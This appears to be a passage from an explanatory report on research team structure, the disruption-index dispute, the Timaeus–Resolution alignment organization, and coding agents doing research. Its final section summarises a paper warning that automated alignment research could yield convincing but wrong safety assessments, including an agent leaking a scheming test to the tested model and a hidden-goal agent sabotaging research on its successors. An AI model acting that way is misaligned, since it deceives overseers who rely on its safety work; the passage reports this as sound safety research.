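People also specialize within a single institution, and more so in large teams. In *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann compared the contribution statements of 12,964 papers. The share of specialists, who did only one or a few tasks, rose with team size and levelled off at around 30% in teams of 15. The share of generalists fell and settled at around 18% in teams of ten. In small teams, more members shared in conceptual work, such as designing the study, than in empirical work, while in larger teams more members shared in empirical work.

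The early Melbourne and Timaeus papers had three to six authors, so one would expect their authors to share much of the thinking. But interdisciplinary teams divided their work more than others did, which suggests that a team of mathematicians and programmers would share less. Haeussler and Sauermann found that teams combining specialists from different fields, such as an engineer and a biologist, divided labour very differently from teams of people who each span fields, such as bioengineers. Liam Carroll and Rohan Hitchcock, who knew the mathematics and also ran experiments, were closer to the bioengineers.

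Specialization may also affect what a team produces. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used the same 89,575 contribution statements and sorted the 25 most common activities into leading and supporting ones. They calculated the fraction of each paper's authors who had a leading role. If two of five authors designed the study and wrote the paper while the other three only collected data, the fraction is 0.4. They called a team flat if its fraction was high and tall if it was low.

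Xu and colleagues found that flat teams were more likely than tall ones to combine topics that rarely appear together. Flat teams' papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Authors in supporting roles published more on flat teams, and authors in leading roles published more on tall ones. These patterns remained when the researchers compared the same person on different teams, though they say it is unclear whether flatness causes them. If it does, a partnership could benefit by having its engineers help choose questions and write papers, without hiring anyone.

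Most of this evidence relies on estimated roles. Few papers include contribution statements, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the fraction of leaders for 16.4 million other papers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the true values, so they captured less than half of the variation. Xu and colleagues also classified roles by verb, treating "lead" as a leading activity and "develop" as a supporting one. These verbs suit laboratory science better than mathematics. An engineer who led the coding would count as a leader, while a mathematician who developed the theory would count as support.

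### What an engineer adds

Citation studies measure the gains from skill and equipment poorly because they compare only teams that finished a paper. Without engineers, a mathematics group might never have published a measurement on a model with billions of parameters, and the data don't include papers that were never written. The studies therefore tend to capture the drawbacks of bringing in distant specialists but miss part of the benefit.

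They also don't separate research software engineers from other people who run experiments or analyze data. A university that lends engineers to its faculty, as Harvard and Princeton do, could measure the benefit more directly. If it had more requests than engineers, it could choose among the projects by lottery and record how long each one took, whether anyone reused the software and whether the results changed the professor's next question. Without a lottery, the results would partly reflect which professors are good at getting help.

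### Remote teams and disruptive papers

Lin, Frey and Wu also tried to measure whether distance makes results less original. They used the disruption index, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it:

D = (N₁ − N₂)/(N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

Here N₁ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N₂ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N₃ is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper without citing the work it builds on, and a negative score means that they usually cite both. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

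Among journal articles from 1960 to 2020, 28% of those by teams in one city had a positive disruption score, against 22% of those whose authors were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. The gap shrank to 20.4% against 19.5% when the researchers adjusted for field, period, team size, the authors' experience and other differences, including who the authors were. Remote teams also introduced new scientific terms less often, in 0.32% of papers against 0.40%. This comparison is unadjusted, but it provides useful support because it doesn't depend on citations.

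Xu and colleagues found that tall teams, too, were more likely to develop existing ideas than to disrupt them. This isn't independent confirmation, because Lingfei Wu is an author of both papers and both use the same index and contribution statements.

### The dispute over the index

In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported in *Nature* that small teams disrupt science while large ones develop it. Their paper helped popularize the disruption index, which they used to measure this. Other researchers have since disputed both the finding and the index.

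Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested how much the finding that larger teams are less disruptive depends on the analyst's choices. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on 108,322 papers, varying the definition of the disruption index, the years of citations counted and the factors adjusted for. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38, and there was no significant effect in 60. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that large teams probably are less disruptive, but by so little that it may not matter in practice.

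Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the index penalizes long reference lists, which large teams tend to have. Suppose 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 50 cite only the references. The score is (30 − 20)/100, or 0.1. If the same paper had listed several more references, 10 of the first 30 papers might also cite one of these, and another 100 papers might cite only the added references. The score for the same discovery would then be (20 − 30)/200, or −0.05.

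When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar lists, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They also proposed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results, and disruption rose with team size on that index too.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They point out that the new index treats obscure and famous references alike. A paper with 100 citations can't get a negative score against a reference with 40, because at most 40 papers can cite both. Long reference lists contain many such works, which push the average up. The new index gives 0.61 to a 1995 paper that extended an earlier discovery about ultracold gases, while the original gives it −0.55. Of 107 Nobel Prize papers that the original index classes as developing earlier work, the new one classes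 106 as disruptive. Lin, Yang and Wu also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to have very low scores.

Neither index beats a simple citation count in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026). The researchers took five groups of celebrated papers, including work behind Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards, and calculated how often each measure scored such a paper higher than an ordinary one. Random scoring would average 50%. The original index averaged 47%, the new one 88% and the citation count 95%. None of the eight indices tested both beat chance in every group and reliably improved on the citation count. Zhou and colleagues admit that celebrated papers are a poor test. The indices are meant to measure how disruptive a paper is, not its chance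 of winning a prize, and celebrated papers have so many citations that an index can hardly improve on the count.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They argue that citation is a complex social practice, and that nobody can interpret an index built on it without knowing why researchers cite some papers and not others. Their objection would apply to both sides.

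The dispute is mainly about team size, but it also weakens the result on remote teams. Lin, Frey and Wu did not adjust for the number of references, so slightly longer reference lists in remote teams' papers might explain a gap of nine papers in a thousand. The dispute doesn't affect their results on who conceives the research, because those don't use the index.

### How far the findings apply to alignment

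Even a sound disruption index would measure the wrong thing for a partnership like the one between Melbourne and Timaeus. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* that a high score means a paper has replaced its best-known predecessor. The Melbourne group's first LLC paper was meant to make Watanabe's theory usable. Later papers that use the LLC have good reason to cite both Watanabe and the Melbourne paper, which would lower the Melbourne paper's score even though it would be a sign of success. None of these studies measures integration, either.

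The remote-team data would also misclassify or leave out much of the partnership's work. Lin, Frey and Wu used only journal articles, while many machine learning papers appear at conferences. They also dropped every paper with an author who listed more than one affiliation, so the sample is largely missing the people who connect a university with a nonprofit. This rule would exclude the 2024 study of developmental stages, because Matthew Farrugia-Roberts listed both Timaeus and Oxford. Murfet at the University of Melbourne and Wei at Monash would count as an onsite team because both universities are in the same city. The first susceptibilities paper would also count as onsite work because all four authors listed Timaeus, although Timaeus's staff mostly worked remotely.

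Averages over millions of papers are also a poor guide to a single partnership. If the adjusted gap of 0.9 percentage points were real and applied to alignment research, a remote group that published 20 papers would produce, on average, about 0.2 fewer disruptive ones than an onsite group. Differences between individual theorists and engineers would easily hide an effect that small.

The findings on coordination and on who conceives the research are more relevant, because people's roles and their contact with one another matter in any field. They are a reason for a partnership to include its engineers before the theorists settle on a question, especially when the engineers are junior and far away. Timaeus partly did this, since its research assistant George Wang was joint first author of the study of developmental stages. But Murfet had the original idea and Timaeus staff led the coding and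 experiments, the pattern that Lin, Frey and Wu found in remote teams.

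## Why the partnership became one organization, and what coding agents change

Murfet gave up tenure at the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to join Timaeus, which put the lead theorist and the engineers in one organization. At the university, he had worked on algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and mathematical physics before turning to learning theory. The partners had been short of senior researchers a year earlier, and as director of research, with no lectures to give, he could spend all his time on the programme. The university lost a supervisor who had drawn several students into the subject.

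### From Timaeus to Resolution

In 2026 Timaeus teamed up with members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had paid for the compression study and hired Edmund Lau. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit. His co-founders were Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute.

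The organization launched as Sequent and renamed itself Resolution two weeks later, because a friend's startup was already called Sequent. The launch probably fell between early May and mid-June 2026, since the announcement cites a paper from May and an interviewer was using the new name on 29 June. "Resolution" refers both to a method of proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities. Watanabe's volume formula depends on Hironaka's theorem about resolution of singularities.

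The job site Simplify dates the announcement of Resolution's first grant to 9 July. Coefficient Giving, which had also funded Timaeus, promised $160 million, 64 times what Timaeus had for 2025. Resolution can count on $108 million of this, and the rest depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the research needs. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. The money will pay for staff, small and medium-sized experiments, and heavy use of AI models, but not for large training runs.

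At launch, the founders aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* describes faster growth, to more than 60 people in six months. According to the board, the lowest engineering grade in Berkeley pays $236,000. Sixty people on the next grade, at $346,000 each, would cost about $21 million a year before benefits. The guaranteed money would cover that for about five years if Resolution spent nothing on compute.

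No university was among the founding institutions. The remaining links with Melbourne seem to be personal. Some researchers work remotely from the city, and Rohan Hitchcock lists both Resolution and the university on his paper about samplers. The founders from government had stronger ties to academia as a whole, since their team ran the £30 million Alignment Project. That project funds an alternative to building one large organization, by giving academics enough money to hire their own engineers.

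### The case for one organization

The founders' main argument for a single organization is that time is short. Irving told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that he expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in roughly two to three years. In its launch announcement, Resolution said that groups in different organizations might share ideas only every six months. That would allow six exchanges in three years, while colleagues who meet weekly would have about 150.

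They expect these exchanges to matter because one theory might fill gaps in another. One line of work at Resolution is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Complexity theorists can analyze debate as a game and look for rules under which honest play is an equilibrium, a point where neither side gains by changing its strategy. But such an equilibrium is useless if training never reaches it, and researchers might be able to use learning theory to work out which equilibria training does reach. Singular learning theory might also show when an intervention during training would have the most effect. It would not show what behaviour to aim for, but debate and similar methods could.

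These combinations are plausible, but so far they are plans. The founders cite their experience of working together as evidence, but they were in separate organizations at the time, which suggests that such ideas can arise without a merger. A merger may make them more frequent. Resolution wants most of its staff in Berkeley, which fits the finding that pairs of scientists conceive research together slightly more often when they work in the same city.

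The second argument for forming one organization is about engineering. The founders wrote that no theory nonprofit had yet affected how companies train their largest models, and that automating research takes more engineering than a small group can do. Resolution has two tracks for engineers. On one, they build AI assistants and systems for running experiments. On the other, they join a research programme, where they scale up its experiments and turn its theory into something testable, much as Timaeus's engineers did for the Melbourne mathematicians.

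Security is a newer reason for an organization to be large. AI companies now sometimes hold back their strongest models for long periods, and may share them only with outsiders who can protect them from theft. A large organization can build one secure system for many projects, whereas ten small groups would each have to build their own. A mathematics department would probably struggle to meet the security requirements because it has visitors and shared servers.

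The founders also believe that one large organization can raise money more easily than several small ones, and they hope eventually to raise at least ten times their initial target of $100 million to $150 million. For now, Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder. Timaeus operated on less money, but it came from several sources, so no single donor could have stopped all of its work.

An AI company could offer the same advantages along with better access to models. Irving once thought that most safety research belonged inside companies for that reason. He now calls this "a bad take" because he thinks company teams explore a narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink. The founders also want to be free to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he welcomed the new organization in *Import AI 461*, partly for these reasons.

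Groupthink could also develop inside Resolution, so the founders chose a federated structure in which a few research directors control their own direction, culture and hiring, and report to Irving. The agent foundations team, which studies the mathematics of agents that reason about themselves and the world around them, shows how much freedom this allows. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the five members don't endorse everything else Resolution does, and that he considers slowing the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical research. This freedom protects variety, but it weakens the case for frequent contact. A team of theorists that sets its own questions and hires its own people could end up with as little contact with Resolution's engineers as Melbourne had with Timaeus.

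### Who trains new theorists?

The founders acknowledged that Resolution might do harm. They wrote that academia and other organizations are the best places to tackle some problems. They also wrote that funders struggle to spend their money because so few experienced researchers are able to start new groups, and that Resolution might add to the shortage by recruiting the same people. They did not plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and they admitted that this could leave early-career researchers with fewer opportunities just when successful automation would make new ideas more valuable.

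By contrast, Timaeus planned in 2023 to spend part of its time bringing scientists into alignment research through concrete projects, and its first hires were research assistants.

Resolution has softened its position since the launch. Gillen's team intends to hire interns and junior researchers after it has recruited more experienced researchers. Resolution's September 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists mentoring among the possible duties of senior staff, though Resolution is looking for applicants with a doctorate or a record of rigorous research. A small part of the Coefficient Giving grant will go to outside projects and shared services, and the founders have asked for ideas on how to create posts for young researchers with their own agendas. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* lists the co-founder's focus as founding organizations and building the field, which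 is useful but does not train researchers in subjects such as algebraic geometry.

None of this replaces a doctoral programme. Lau had been a doctoral student for about three years when he wrote the first LLC paper, and Liam Carroll led his experimental paper about four years after his master's thesis. Resolution can pay people like them very well once they know the subject, but someone else has to spend years teaching them first.

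How much this matters depends mostly on when superintelligence arrives. If Irving's estimate is right, a student who starts a doctorate now will probably finish too late to help, and hiring experienced people is the sensible choice. But Irving told Reed that it could take 10 to 20 years. In that case the field will need theorists who are still in school or university, and Resolution will be relying on training that other institutions paid for. Those institutions are getting weaker in this area. Melbourne has lost Murfet to Timaeus and Wei to Monash, and Transformer reports that AI companies themselves increasingly do the work of making models safe.

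### Agents in the engineer's role

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software with limited human help, may soon reduce professors' need to borrow engineers. Resolution's founders believe that improvements in these agents since late 2025 have made it feasible to automate experiments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. It divided research between two AI systems, much as a university and a nonprofit might. The Researcher designed experiments and interpreted the results but could not write or run the experiment code. The Coder programmed each experiment, ran it on a single H100 GPU and reported back. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, while 20 models served in turn as the Researcher. The pairs worked on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.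 Each attempt could use up to 40 GPU-hours over five days.

Twenty-four people with research experience in the relevant area also took the Researcher's place, at least two for each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the GPU, and a human attempt cost $9,123, including the expert's time.

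Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether dividing the work made a difference, by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its efficiency was 0.80 times the human standard when it worked alone and 0.84 times when it designed experiments for a separate Coder. The difference is well within the margin of error, and working alone cost about half as much. This suggests that separating design from programming need not do much harm, but the margin of error is wide enough that a substantial effect in either direction is possible. The Researcher and the Coder were also the same model, so they had the same background knowledge, unlike most pairs of mathematicians and software engineers.

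At under $300 an attempt, a department could afford this kind of help without creating an engineering post. However, every task in the study fitted on one GPU, whereas the susceptibility measurement on the nine-billion-parameter reward model took about 2,000 GPU-hours. An agent could help write the software for such a measurement, but the department would still have to find the computing time. It would also have to pay for the agent's use of a model, and might not have access to the strongest models. If agents take over more of the programming, compute and access to models may become the most useful things a nonprofit can offer a theorist.

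Resolution is still hiring engineers, and its founders expect much of the engineers' work to be mundane. The engineers need to write instructions for coding agents, build tests that catch bad code, and set up tools that let a model check its work against a model from a different family. This work is similar to maintaining a shared sampling package, except that most of the package's users are now coding agents.

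### Agents in the theorist's role

Theory may become easier to automate too. Irving told Reed that it could be unusually suitable because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical checks and verify proofs. The founders pointed out that frontier models had just disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

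Some research on the LLC would be easier to hand to a model than the rest. Lau and colleagues conjectured that replacing a hard boundary with a Gaussian restraint leaves the coefficient unchanged. This conjecture is precise, so a model could try to prove or refute it, and a proof checker could confirm the answer. The question of why the sampler works on large networks is harder to delegate because nobody has worked out what theorem to prove. Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The Melbourne group's most important contribution was arguably a choice of definition. Watanabe had defined the coefficient for the whole parameter space, and the group decided to measure it around one trained network.

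At the launch, the founders wrote that models certainly did not have as much of this judgement as the best human researchers. Within months, Jaffe and Sherburn showed that a model could beat experts at one part of it, choosing the next experiment on a given problem. They did not test whether models can choose which problems are worth solving, and they designed their tasks to have a clear score. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the score visible. Still, the result is a reason for caution in LLC research on language models, where nobody knows the right answer.

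The study provides little evidence about whether people are more inventive than AI systems. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from AI systems. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions.

People were clearly better at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Repeating runs so rarely would be dangerous in LLC estimation, where separate chains can give different values and a change of settings can shift them all.

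### Proofs and experiments as filters

Resolution deals with unreliable agents by checking theory and experiment against each other. It can use experiments to catch theories that work only on paper, and proofs to catch experimental results that were luck. The founders call these two filters against false progress. They think the filters allow more automated research to run at once, because people would have fewer bad results to sort out by hand.

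Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. If 90% of the right ideas and 20% of the wrong ones pass experimental tests, 90 right ideas and 180 wrong ones remain, so only a third of the remaining ideas are right. Adding an equally accurate theoretical check, with errors independent of the experimental ones, leaves 81 right ideas and 36 wrong ones, so 69% are right. But if the theoretical check passes every wrong idea that passed the experiments, 81 right ideas and all 180 wrong ones remain, and the share that is right falls slightly, to 31%.

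The benefit therefore depends on how independent the checks are. A proof about deep linear networks and an experiment on Pythia could easily fail for different reasons. If one model writes the proof, programs the experiment and interprets both, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. The founders also accept that their theories will describe simplified systems, so even a formal proof will leave something for experiments to test.

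*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why errors of this kind could be hard to find. Two of Resolution's founders, Pfau and Irving, co-wrote the paper, which is one of the more detailed warnings about their own plan. It considers a programme in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe. Even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, such a programme could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

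They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. People are reliable at some fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus, but much worse at others, such as judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a future, more capable one. Training an agent on human approval for such tasks teaches it to produce work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss.

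Even crisp tasks can contain fuzzy decisions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for hidden scheming and saves it in a file whose name reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. Similarly, in LLC estimation, an agent told to find stable sampler settings could choose a step size at which the basic sampler returns plausible but wrong values. The program would still run without errors and might pass its tests.

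Correlated mistakes make the problem worse. Ten papers that each give some evidence that a model is safe look convincing together, but if they all rest on the same false assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one. Human researchers also share assumptions, but agents may share more of them, because many are copies of one model or have learned from the same data. Two universities that repeat each other's work with the same agent would therefore be less independent than they appear. Using models from different families, as Resolution plans to do, should help to the extent that their training differs.

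Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that people can't judge well. Developers can train them on similar tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over, or they can break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. With the first approach, it is hard to measure whether the skill carried over. The second still leaves some parts to human judgement, and there is no good existing method for recombining answers whose errors are correlated.

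They set aside the separate danger of deliberate sabotage. If the first safety assessment is wrong and the agent is already pursuing a hidden goal, it could undermine the research meant to align its successors.

Resolution considers the limits of delegation an open question. Its philosophy team is recruiting people to study which conceptual work, if any, models should do and how to check it. In research on the LLC, a good checker has to know the theory well enough to doubt a plausible number and the software well enough to trace its source. Lau, Carroll and Hitchcock learned both at Melbourne and in the projects around it, partly by running small experiments of the kind a professor might now give to an agent.
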